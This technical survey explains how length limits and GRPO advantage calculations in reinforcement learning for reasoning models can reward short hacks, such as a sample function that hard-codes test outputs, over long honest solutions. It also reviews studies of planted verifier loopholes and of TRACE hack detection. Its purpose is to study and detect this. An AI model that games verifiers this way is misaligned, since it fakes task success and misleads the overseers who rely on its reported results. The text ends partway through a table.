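# Length limits in reasoning-model reinforcement learning and their bias toward short reward hacks

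## How reasoning models are trained on checkable tasks under a length limit

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers produce such models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works best where a program can check the answers, so much of the training material consists of mathematics problems with a known final answer and programming problems with test cases.

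The training system stops any attempt that reaches a maximum length and usually counts it as a failure. The automatic check is also imperfect, so a model can sometimes pass it without solving the problem. If attempts that game the check are short and attempts that really solve the problem are long, the length limit lowers the average reward for solving the problem but not for gaming the check.

### One training step

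*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes a training step that uses 32 problems. The current model writes 16 responses to each problem, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. A complete response, including its reasoning, is called a rollout, so one step uses 512 rollouts.

A verifier then scores each rollout. For mathematics, DeepSeek required the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a simple rule compared it with the known answer. For competition programming, a compiler ran the program against predefined test cases. A separate format reward checked that the reasoning was between the designated tags, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as the judge because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges in large training runs.

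A raw score does not settle how strongly to reinforce a rollout, since a pass is unremarkable on an easy problem and informative on a hard one. DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many later projects adopted, and which compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. If a group of $G$ rollouts earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, rollout $i$ receives the advantage

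$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The mean serves as the baseline. A positive advantage means that training reinforces the rollout, and a negative one that training discourages it.

In a group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the baseline and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each failing one gets −1. If only one rollout passes, the baseline is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A rare success therefore gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Olmo 3* (2025) drops such groups from training.

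Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, use a variant that subtracts the baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would turn the ±1 of the example into ±0.5. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives a failure a reward of −1, where others give 0. This doesn't change the advantages under the full formula. In the example, the rewards would become 1, 1, −1 and −1, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages would still be ±1.

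The step ends with an update to the model. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage equally to all of its tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that the model writes in. An advantage of +1 makes each token somewhat more probable given the text before it, and an advantage of −1 makes each token less probable, including those in sound stretches of reasoning. Many recipes also average over all the tokens in a group, as *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) does, so a rollout of 30,000 tokens weighs sixty times as much as one of 500. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose this weighting deliberately in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, so that long correct rollouts get more reinforcement and long failures get a harsher penalty. The updated model then writes the rollouts for the next step.

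### Why rollouts have a maximum length

A model will sometimes reason for a very long time or repeat itself without stopping. Developers therefore set a length limit, the maximum number of tokens a rollout may contain.

Memory is one constraint. While a model writes, the hardware stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them for each new one, so memory use grows with the response. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes production workloads in which the memory used by a single response grows from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes. When memory runs out, the system has to evict some half-written responses and later redo part of the work.

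Time is probably the bigger constraint. Generating rollouts took 63% to 87% of each training iteration in the three workloads that Qin and colleagues measured. A survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collects earlier measurements of about 70% to over 90%. A few very long rollouts account for much of this time. A model generates one token after another, so idle processors can do little to speed up a single response, and in the standard synchronous design the update starts only after the last rollout finishes. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that in tests on mathematics, code and other tasks, three quarters of responses ended within about 1,100 tokens, while the longest ran to 16,000. *BatchGen* (2026) reports a more extreme case in which the last eight or fewer of 256 responses generated in parallel,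 each over 40,000 tokens, took between 30% and 80% of the total generation time.

Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by starting new problems while the slowest responses finish. But they have their own length bias. Qin and colleagues point out that short responses finish sooner and so tend to be overrepresented in the early batches.

Sometimes the length limit comes from the model, because developers prepared it to handle only a certain amount of text at once. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with a maximum sequence of 32,000 tokens, so its rollouts could be at most 31,000 tokens long.

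Within these constraints, the exact limit is a fairly practical choice. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) set it at 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of rollouts would exceed it when training began. *PAEC* (2026) used 3,072 tokens because computing power was short, and about a tenth of its rollouts hit the limit at the start. Large developers have the computing power for much higher limits, as the following examples show (K stands for thousand).

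| Source | Training | Length limit in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* | Reinforcement learning stage | 31K |
| Liu and colleagues | Mathematics and code, in stages | 8K, 16K, 24K, 32K |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Competitive programming | 118K |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Software agent, up to 200 turns | 256K for the whole context |
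| Mehta and Chen | Software agent, up to 250 turns | 32,768 per turn, 258,048 for the whole context |

In the last two rows, an agent is a model that works in turns. It runs a command or edits a file, reads the result and continues. Its rollouts can hit either a limit on a single turn or a limit on the entire exchange.

Many rollouts may reach even a generous limit, depending on how much the model writes and how hard the problems are. Liu and colleagues started from a model that already reasoned at length, and about 30% of its outputs exceeded their initial limit of 8,000 tokens.

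### What a cut-off response earns

A rollout that reaches the length limit stops there, usually in the middle of its reasoning. The verifier checks a final answer or a program, and both come at the end, so a cut-off mathematics response has no boxed answer to compare, and a cut-off programming response has either no code or half a function that will not run. The response fails, however good its reasoning was. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results, warns that too low a limit gives valid reasoning zero reward. The effect appeared in Phi-4-reasoning's training curve, where reward levelled off as the share of cut-off responses rose.

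Some responses that reach the limit can still pass, because the model gives its answer and then keeps writing. According to *CreditFilter* (2026), an untrained base model reached a limit of 20,480 tokens after boxing an answer in 3.8% to 5.0% of its samples, depending on the problem set. A verifier that searches the whole text for a box could pass those. On the same problem sets, the model reached the limit without boxing an answer in 10.6% to 22.5% of samples, so most of the samples that reached the limit would fail.

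When a response is cut off, the verifier finds no correct answer, and the designer has to decide how to treat that result. Liu and colleagues describe the choice as giving the response a negative reward or excluding it from the update. Treating it as a failure is the common default, and *DAPO* (2025), an influential open training recipe, describes it as such before proposing alternatives. Often this default needs no special rule. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the reward is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for everything else, so a missing answer gets the same reward as a wrong one.

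Another reason to penalize cut-off responses is that designers want models to finish. In the stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that trained the model to follow precise instructions, the developers noticed that it was using far more tokens than the tasks needed, and they gave zero reward to any response that didn't finish within the limit. Mehta and Chen went further in two of their five runs. They took the lower of zero and the advantage for any turn cut off at its token limit, then subtracted 0.1, so training discourages that turn even if the rollout succeeds. Pressure to deliver an answer works. In the main run of *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the share of rollouts without a valid final answer, for whatever reason, fell from 40.8% to 2.7%, even as the median rollout grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens.

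### Passing the check without solving the problem

Passing the verifier is only a proxy for solving the task. An honest solution is an attempt to solve the task as intended, whether or not it succeeds. A hack is an attempt to get the verifier's reward without solving the task. The simplest hack in programming is hard-coding, or returning stored outputs for known test inputs instead of computing them.

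Suppose a problem asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the prompt shows two examples: `[3, 1, 2]` should give `[1, 2, 3]`, and `[5, 4]` should give `[4, 5]`. A hard-coded response might be:

```python
def sort_list(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    if xs == [5, 4]:
        return [4, 5]
    return xs
```

An honest one inserts each number at its proper place in a new list:

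```python
def sort_list(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        i = 0
        while i < len(out) and out[i] <= x:
            i += 1
        out.insert(i, x)
    return out
```

If the verifier tests only the two examples from the prompt, both functions pass and both rollouts earn a reward of 1. GRPO then gives them the same advantage, because it computes advantages from rewards alone. Adding tests does not necessarily help. The hard-coded function returns any other list unchanged, so it also passes on `[1, 2, 3]`, a one-element list and an empty list. Only a new, unsorted input such as `[2, 9, 4]` exposes it.

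Test suites with such gaps occur in real training data. Liu and colleagues warn that overly simple test cases let wrong programs through, and they found that both this error and faulty tests that reject correct programs were more common in code than in mathematics. Mehta and Chen grade their software tasks with hidden tests, and a rollout must pass every one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also uses an all-or-nothing reward for programming, to prevent hacking. Hard-coding two cases out of ten would earn 0.2 if the reward were proportional to the tests passed, but it earns nothing under the all-or-nothing rule. This protection still depends on the test suite, because a model that has memorized or can predict every input can earn full reward by storing the outputs.

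For a task as easy as sorting, the honest program is about as short as the hack, and no realistic length limit would affect either. On a harder problem, finding a correct algorithm may take tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, with a real chance that the model reaches the limit before it writes the program. Copying out the expected outputs for a couple of visible examples takes a few lines however hard the problem is. The length limit can therefore affect whether training reinforces the honest solution or the hack.

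## How scoring cut-off responses as failures favours short hacks

On a given problem, let an honest solution pass the verifier with probability $q$ if it has room to finish, and let the length limit stop a share $t$ of honest solutions before they do. Let a hack pass with probability $p$, and assume that it is too short ever to reach the limit. If a pass earns 1 and everything else earns 0, an honest solution earns $q(1-t)$ on average and a hack earns $p$. Honest solutions earn more only if

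$$q(1-t) > p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad t < 1 - \frac{p}{q}.$$

Suppose $q = 0.6$ and $p = 0.4$. Without a length limit, honest solutions earn 0.6 on average and hacks earn 0.4. If the limit cuts off half of the honest solutions, their average falls to 0.3, below the hacks' 0.4. Hacks earn more whenever the limit cuts off more than $1 - 0.4/0.6$, or one third, of honest solutions.

The threshold depends heavily on how well the hack works. For $q = 0.6$:

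| Hack's pass rate | Cut-off rate above which the hack earns more |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.55 | 8% |

The limit reduces the reward for honest solutions but leaves the hack's reward unchanged, since the hack passes equally often under any limit. The same inequality holds for a verifier that gives partial credit, with $p$ and $q$ as average rewards instead of pass rates.

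*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) deliberately scores cut-off responses as failures to make models concise. *PAEC* warns of "an implicit selection pressure against excessively long generations". Neither paper is about hacks, but this pressure also favours hacking if the short responses that pass are hacks.

### From average reward to advantage

If 90% of rollouts in the example are honest solutions and 10% are hacks, the baseline is $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.31$. Before division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is then −0.01 for honest solutions and +0.09 for hacks. The limit reverses both signs, since with no cut-offs the baseline would be 0.58 and the average advantages would be +0.02 for honest solutions and −0.18 for hacks.

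Training still reinforces each honest solution that passes, with an advantage of +0.69, but only 30% of honest solutions pass. The other 70% each get an advantage of −0.31.

The 0.10 gap between the two behaviours matters more than the size of the −0.01 average, and it stays the same whatever the proportion of hacks. If hacks grew to half of all rollouts, the baseline would be 0.35 and the averages −0.05 and +0.05.

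The mix does affect the speed of the change. In a simplified model that hacks with probability $x$ and otherwise works honestly, the gradient of average reward with respect to the log-odds of hacking is

$$x(1-x)\,\bigl(p - q(1-t)\bigr).$$

At $x = 0.1$ this equals 0.009, and at $x = 0.001$ it is about ninety times smaller. A rare hack therefore spreads slowly at first, even when it receives more reward than honest solutions.

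$t$ can also change, because the model can learn to finish sooner. In the *PAEC* runs, the cut-off rate fell quickly from about a tenth and stayed low. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave zero reward to responses past a fixed length and, with some changes to the training algorithm, shortened a model's output by over 70% without losing accuracy. Honest solutions could evidently be made much shorter. In the example, the honest solutions would again earn more reward than the hacks if their cut-off rate fell below one third and they remained as accurate. So the outcome depends partly on whether honest solutions get shorter before hacks become common.

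### A group of eight rollouts

A single group can reinforce a hack much more strongly than these averages suggest. If seven of the eight rollouts for a problem are honest solutions that reach the limit and the other is a hack that passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The hack's advantage is then $0.875/0.33 \approx 2.65$, while each cut-off response gets about −0.38.

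Now suppose that the developers raise the limit and five of the seven honest solutions pass. The mean reward is then 0.75, and the advantages look quite different:

| | Passing hack | Passing honest solution | Failed honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stops all seven | +2.65 | none | −0.38 |
| Higher limit, five pass | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The hack is the same response with the same reward, but with the higher limit its advantage is less than a quarter as large, and five honest solutions are reinforced as strongly as it is. Training still doesn't discourage a hack that works, because every pass has a positive advantage in a group with both passes and failures.

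Dividing by the standard deviation makes the contrast larger. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that a correct rollout's advantage then grows as $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$, where $s$ is the share of rollouts that pass, so it has no upper bound as successes become rare. Without the division, the hack's advantage would fall from 0.875 to 0.25 when the limit rises. Liu, Dong and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. If that were 0.4, for example, the hack in the first group would get an advantage of 2.19 instead of 2.65. They made the change because cut-offs were destabilizing training. Before training, the variance of their model's advantages was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000.

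When only one sample in a group succeeds, all of the positive reinforcement comes from that sample. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that such updates are noisy because they depend on whatever that sample contains. Here the sample is a hack, so the update includes no successful honest attempt at the problem.

If the hack had failed too, every response in the group would have had the same score, and the model would have learned nothing from it. Groups with uniform scores are common. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular datasets. Only 46.9% of problems in one dataset and 27.1% in the other produced a mix of passes and failures. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run on hard competition mathematics in which, at about 70% of training steps, every attempt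 in every group failed.

In a procedure called dynamic sampling, *DAPO* discards groups whose responses all pass or all fail, as *Olmo 3* does, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. It would discard a group of eight honest solutions that were all cut off, but it keeps the group above because the hack passes.

Suppose the length limit cuts off every honest solution to a problem, one rollout in ten is a hack, and hacks pass 40% of the time. Then 4% of rollouts pass, and about 28% of groups of eight contain at least one pass. With the groups of sixteen that *DAPO* uses, the figure is 48%. Dynamic sampling keeps only these groups, in which every passing rollout is a hack.

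Dynamic sampling does not create the preference for the hack, because the groups it discards would not have changed the model. Replacing them puts more contributing groups alongside the hack's group, but it also makes each full batch a stronger update. Dynamic sampling can help honest solutions too, since it selects problems only by their rewards and keeps one with a rare honest success as readily as one with a rare hack. Early in training, Liu, Dong and colleagues found that all 16 rollouts earned zero on nearly half of their problems, mainly because of cut-offs. Without dynamic sampling, their model's responses settled at about 2,000 tokens under a limit of 4,000. With it, responses first became shorter and then grew to use the available length.

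### Whether the premises hold

The length limit can make hacking the better-rewarded behaviour only if the verifier is exploitable, the model sometimes tries the hack, honest solutions are longer than hacks, and cut-off responses could have succeeded.

A length limit can favour hacks only if some hacks pass the verifier. If none do, then $p = 0$, and honest solutions earn more reward at any cut-off rate below 100%. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a case close to this. It examined 700 responses to competitive programming problems from a model trained by reinforcement learning and found hacks in 60. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, and the one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm. Of the other 640 responses, 565 (88%) passed. With such tests, a length limit could hardly make hacks earn more reward than honest solutions.

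However, the result comes from a benchmark's hidden tests, and training tests can be weaker. When a check covers only the final answer, a model can also pass it by guessing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models learn to guess and verify because a final-answer reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by searching, but the paper doesn't test this with a training experiment.

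GRPO can reinforce a hack only if the model sometimes writes it. The *X-Coder* model wrote hacks in 8.6% of the inspected responses, and 56 of these 60 hacks hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs. But the model had already been trained, so this rate is weak evidence of how often an untrained model would hack.

Some experiments on hacking describe the hacks to the model in advance, so it doesn't have to discover them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the task, to say that the environment may be open to two hacks, hard-coding and a command that ends the program before any test can fail. Results from such a setup are better evidence of what happens after a model discovers a hack than of how likely it is to discover one.

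**Honest solutions that are longer.** The simple inequality assumes that no hack reaches the limit. If the limit stops a share $u$ of hacks, they earn $p(1-u)$, and honest solutions earn more when

$$q(1-t) > p(1-u).$$

If the limit cuts off honest solutions and hacks at the same rate, it scales both rewards down by the same factor and doesn't change which is higher. In the main example, if the limit also stopped half of the hacks, honest solutions would earn 0.3 and hacks 0.2. This could happen if the model reasons at length about the real problem before giving up and hard-coding the outputs. The limit applies to the whole response, including the reasoning, so a hack can be cut off even if its program is only three lines long. The next section discusses the length of the whole response.

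The calculations so far assume that cut-off honest solutions would have passed as often as those that finish. They may well have passed less often, because a model often writes more when it is making no progress. Let $q$ now be the pass rate of honest solutions that finish, and let $c$ be the rate at which the cut-off ones would have passed with more room. Without the limit, the average reward for honest solutions would be $q(1-t) + ct$, so the limit lowers their average reward by $ct$.

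If $c = 0$ in the main example, honest solutions earn 0.3 with or without the limit, and the hack earns more in either case, so the limit doesn't cause the hack's advantage. The limit reverses the order only if $c$ exceeds 0.2, because honest solutions would then earn $0.3 + 0.5c$ without the limit, which is more than the hack's 0.4.

Ordinary training records don't show $c$, because they don't include what a cut-off response would have gone on to answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats responses that reach a token limit as censored data, a statistical term for observations that stop before the outcome is known. Measuring $c$ requires letting these responses continue past the limit and checking whether they end in a correct answer.

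Some evidence suggests that $c$ is low. Mu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that most overlong responses were wrong or endlessly repetitive. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) examined 45,000 responses from three models under a limit of 65,536 tokens. Only 31 reached it, and 25 of those ended in an exact repeating loop. Cutting the same outputs at 32,768 tokens would have removed just seven correct answers. The bias is close to zero for those models and tasks at limits this high.

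Tighter limits can stop useful work. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a model trained to imitate a stronger one picked up the stronger model's habit of working through cases in prose, and at one checkpoint 65.3% of its responses reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. One of these responses was to an algebra problem that, according to the paper, the model could still solve. The training method raised accuracy among finished responses from 0.656 to 0.845, but it appeared to be the most damaging in the study because the grader counted cut-off responses as wrong. The accuracy of finished responses doesn't show how many of the others would have been correct, but with about two thirds of responses cut off, some probably would have been.

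Sometimes the model has already solved the problem when it reaches the limit. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding performance, found that many cut-off runs contained a complete solution earlier in their output or reasoning. If the verifier finds and runs that code, the response can still pass and should not count towards $t$. If the verifier checks only the end, the limit deprives the model of a reward it had earned.

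*Sample More to Think Less* (2025) sorts a GRPO-trained model's responses to hard mathematics problems into four equal groups by length. From shortest to longest, their accuracies are 83%, 85%, 65% and 60%, which average 73%. As a rough estimate, a tighter limit that cut off only the longest quarter, and changed nothing else, would lower the average to 58%. This loss of 15 percentage points is somewhat less than the 18 that would follow if accuracy were 73% at every length.

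On those problems, a hack that passed 65% of the time would earn less than honest work without a length limit and more with one. A hack that passed 40% of the time would earn less either way, and one that passed 80% of the time would earn more either way.

### Why hard problems are most exposed

Harder problems take more tokens to solve. In a pool of 3,000 problems, *The Halt Vector* (2026) found that correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. A uniform limit therefore cuts off more of the honest solutions to hard problems. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a 4,096-token limit cut off 25% of a small reasoning model's responses to easy logic puzzles and 90% of its responses to hard ones before training.

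A hack earns more reward on average than honest work when $p/q > 1 - t$, where $p$ is the hack's pass rate, $q$ is the honest pass rate when there is room to finish, and $t$ is the fraction of honest responses cut off. The hack's pass rate must exceed three quarters of that honest pass rate when 25% of honest responses are cut off, but only a tenth of it when 90% are.

Harder problems can also shift the pass rates in the hack's favour. A correct algorithm is harder to find, so $q$ falls, but copying two expected outputs from the prompt remains easy, so $p$ may not fall much. Suppose that a hack passes 10% of the time on both easy and hard problems, and that $q$ is 0.9 on the easy ones and 0.3 on the hard ones. With the cut-off rates from the puzzles, honest solutions earn 0.675 on easy problems, far more than the hack's 0.1, but only 0.03 on hard problems. They would have earned 0.3 on the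 hard problems if none had been cut off, so the limit puts the hack ahead there.

The response lengths in *Sample More to Think Less* show the same pattern in a less extreme form. A limit of 24,000 tokens would have cut off at most a quarter of the responses to hard problems and reduced the average reward by at most about a fifth. On very hard problems, it would have cut off roughly half of the responses and reduced the average reward by about 40%.

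Difficulty stops mattering in this way once a problem is beyond the model. If $q$ is already below $p$, the hack earns more under any limit. *Max Out GRPO Signal* reports that ordinary GRPO produced a correct answer within 16 tries on only about 35% of the paper's hard problems. A longer limit might not have helped with many of the rest. The limit most affects problems that the model can solve, but usually only with a long response.

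### A separate bias from dividing by length

The original GRPO formula has another length effect that doesn't depend on cut-offs. It averages the loss over the tokens within each response before averaging across responses, so each token's weight is the advantage divided by the response's length. If a 500-token hack and a 10,000-token honest solution both pass with an advantage of +1, each token of the hack gets 20 times the weight of each token of the honest solution.

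*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified a bias caused by dividing each response's loss by its length, and found the same division in five popular open-source training codebases. The division favours short correct responses. It also favours long incorrect ones, because their penalty is spread over more tokens. In the paper's experiments, ordinary GRPO kept making responses longer even after reward growth slowed. Removing both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards largely stopped this and made incorrect responses much shorter.

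The update from the group of eight depends on the averaging method. Suppose the passing hack has 500 tokens and the seven cut-off responses have 16,000 each. With the original averaging, the hack's total weight is +2.65 and the seven cut-off responses together have −2.65, so the update reinforces the hack as strongly as it discourages the long attempts. With the token-level averaging that *DAPO* and many later recipes use, the cut-off responses have about 32 times the hack's total weight, so most of the update makes long reasoning less likely. Token-level averaging removes the extra weight on each of the hack's tokens, but it doesn't protect honest solutions that reach the limit.

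Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that dividing by length matters little in GRPO, because positive and negative contributions roughly balance. They find a stronger effect in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a related algorithm that measures how far the updated model has moved from the one that generated the rollouts over whole responses instead of single tokens. Both algorithms ignore, or clip, data for which the model has already moved too far. GSPO clips entire responses, and in the usual configuration it clips more failures than successes. The remaining successes then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones.

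Training the same vision-language model with both algorithms under otherwise identical settings produced longer responses over time with GRPO and steadily shorter ones with GSPO. Multiplying each response's loss by its length corrected the bias. Response length also depended on the training data. Under GSPO, responses got shorter when the model trained on one dataset alone, but longer when the data also included mathematics problems that needed more reasoning.

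*ReSPO* (2026) describes another length effect in GSPO, in how it corrects for rollouts that an older version of the model wrote. GSPO bases this correction on the average change in log-probability per token, so a short and a long response with the same average get the same correction, even if the total change is far larger for the long one. With an average change of 0.001 per token, a 500-token response has become about 1.6 times as likely, and a 10,000-token response about 22,000 times as likely.

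None of these effects requires a response to reach the length limit, so raising the limit does not remove them.

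## Whether hacks are shorter than honest solutions

The length limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, so whether a hack stays within it depends mainly on how much the model writes before it hacks. A hack can need much less reasoning than the model writes, and an experiment on detecting hacks measured both amounts.

### How much reasoning a hack needs

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, introduced TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), a method for finding hacks that the written reasoning doesn't reveal. It measures how early in its reasoning a model could already have earned the reward. For a single response, the procedure is:

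1. Cut the reasoning off at several points between its start and its end.
2. At each cut, close the reasoning and make the model answer immediately.
3. Estimate the expected reward at that cut. For mathematics, this is the share of five sampled answers that the verifier accepts. For code, it is the share of tests that one program passes, or full reward if the program exploits a loophole in the verifier.
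4. Plot expected reward against the share of the reasoning used, and take the area under the curve.

If TRACE cuts the reasoning off at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length, a model that copies a leaked answer might have expected rewards of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an area of 0.975. A model that has to work out the answer might have 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, which gives an area of 0.275. TRACE flags a response as a hack if its area exceeds the average for the same model before reinforcement learning, when the model is assumed not to hack.

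To test the method, Wang and colleagues planted loopholes and trained several instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model to exploit them.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears as the problem's ID number | Any negative number passes |
| Code | The prompt includes a correct solution and tells the model not to use it | Any program containing the keyword `else` passes |

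They labelled a response a hack if it passed with the leaked answer but the model failed when given a wrong answer instead, or if the response failed under a repaired verifier.

They then scored detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that get flagged, and equals 1 when detection is perfect. For a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, trained with the loophole in the prompt, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 in mathematics and 0.6 in code. A much larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of hacking reached about 0.7 in mathematics and less than 0.1 in code. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 in mathematics when only a quarter of the problems leaked their answers, or when the verifier was faulty for only half of them.

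The mathematics result is good evidence that these hacks need little reasoning, because the trained model could often give the leaked answer almost as soon as it began reasoning. The code result is weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues also note that a model would produce a large area without hacking if it reached the right answer honestly and then kept reasoning.

The planted loopholes also took very little text to use. In a further experiment, the leaked answer appeared as a small calculation with up to three steps, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. A 7-billion-parameter model took longer to learn the hack as the number of steps grew, although its reward eventually came close to 1 in every version. The model also had to write out the calculation to use it, so a hack's minimum length depends on the loophole.

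### How much the model writes anyway

TRACE measures a share of the model's reasoning, not a number of tokens. If a model could give the leaked answer after 5% of a 10,000-token response but writes the other 95% anyway, an 8,000-token limit still cuts the response off.

When the prompt leaked the answer to a mathematics problem, the hacking model's reasoning length changed during training in much the same way as that of an honest counterpart, so length did not distinguish the two. In some responses, the hacking model worked through the problem, reached a wrong number, and then "corrected" it to the leaked one.

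The hack for the verifier that accepted negative numbers could be as little as one token longer than an honest solution. In one response, the model worked through a problem about arranging books, found 115,200 arrangements, and answered −115,200. A length limit would cut off such a response about as often as an honest one, so it would not change which received more reward.

The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, by contrast, stopped writing any reasoning before its program when trained on code with the `else` loophole. Wang and colleagues had to leave it out of that comparison because there was no reasoning for TRACE or the monitoring model to examine.

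These experiments had length limits of only 1,024 tokens for mathematics and 600 for code, which left little room for honest and hacked responses to differ in length. They show that a hack can be as long as an honest solution, but they are poor evidence of how their lengths would compare on a problem that takes 30,000 tokens to solve.

The TRACE curves also suggest why hacks might become shorter under a tight limit. The reward in these runs was 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise, so a hacking model that finished within the limit got no extra reward for dropping unnecessary reasoning. If the limit starts to cut responses off, shorter responses are more likely to earn the reward. A model that copies a leaked answer can drop most of its reasoning and still pass, while an honest model that drops the same share will often fail. The cut-off rate for hacks could therefore fall towards zero while the rate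 for honest solutions stayed high, even if the two started out equal. This is a prediction, and testing it would require training the same model under several limits.

Two control runs in Chaudhry (2026), *Is It RL or Data?*, give some indirect evidence about response length when the reward doesn't depend on solving the problem. The study used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems that ask for a count, sum or similar result after several operations on a range of integers. The main runs rewarded correct answers. One control rewarded any response that finished within the length limit and stated an answer, even a wrong one, and the other assigned rewards at random. All the runs used the same problems and 19,200 rollouts.

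Dividing each run's training tokens by its rollouts gives about 1,200 tokens per rollout with the correctness reward, 560 with the reward for stating an answer, and 480 with the random reward. Rollouts were less than half as long when the reward didn't depend on correctness. Because the two controls had similar lengths, the difference seems to come from the correctness reward making responses longer rather than from an easy reward making them much shorter. But each control was a single run, and the model rewarded for stating an answer still got 63.7% of test problems right, compared with 67.3% before training. It was still solving most of the problems, so its average doesn't directly measure how long hacks are.

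### Whether long honest attempts would have passed

The length limit takes reward from honest solutions only if the long ones would otherwise have passed. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped 268 responses to competitive programming problems by reasoning length. The table shows how many in each group passed.

| Reasoning tokens | All problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
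| Under 10,000 | 76 of 79 (96%) | 46 of 47 | 22 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 68 of 93 (73%) | 14 of 15 | 30 of 35 | 24 of 43 |
| 20,000–32,000 | 25 of 96 (26%) | 1 of 1 | 11 of 27 | 13 of 68 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to problem difficulty. Harder problems lead to longer reasoning and also have lower pass rates, so length may not cause the failures. Hard problems make up 10% of the shortest group and 71% of the longest.

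The three difficulty labels explain about half of the decline. If every response had passed at the average rate for its difficulty level, the pass rate would have fallen from 84% in the shortest group to 48% in the longest, a drop of 35 percentage points instead of the observed 70. The rest of the decline occurs within difficulty levels. On hard problems alone, the pass rate falls from 100% to 56% to 19% as responses get longer. Some of this probably reflects differences in difficulty among the problems labelled hard, and some may come from attempts that went wrong early and never recovered.

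It doesn't matter much for the length limit which explanation is right, because in both cases the responses it would cut off are the ones least likely to have passed. A 20,000-token limit on reasoning would have stopped 36% of these responses but removed only 15% of the passes, lowering the overall pass rate from 63% to 54%.

The loss is larger on hard problems, where the same limit would have stopped 57% of the responses and lowered the pass rate from 38% to 27%. If the long attempts had been as likely to pass as the short ones, the pass rate would have fallen to 16%. The limit would make a short hack more successful than honest work on these problems only if the hack passed between 27% and 38% of the time. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, only 8 of the 119 responses to hard problems would have passed, and the range would widen to between 7% and 38%.

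These calculations assume that the model would write the same responses under a tighter limit. They may also understate how often long attempts succeed, because some of the failures in the longest group probably ran out of tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model used all 32,768 tokens in its budget without producing a complete program on about 12 of the 268 problems per evaluation run, down from about 22 before training. Even if 12 more responses in the longest group had passed, its pass rate would have been only 39%.

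### How often honest responses reach the limit

About 10% of responses were cut off at the start of the *PAEC* runs, compared with about 30% for Liu, Yang and colleagues. Chaudhry shows how much the cut-off rate can vary for a single model. The study compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own responses that passed the verifier. Both methods used a limit of 4,352 tokens and gave zero reward to cut-off responses. The test problems resembled the training problems, while a set of unfamiliar problems had wider number ranges and six to eight operations instead of two to five.

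| Model | Cut off on test problems | Cut off on unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3% | 13.0% |
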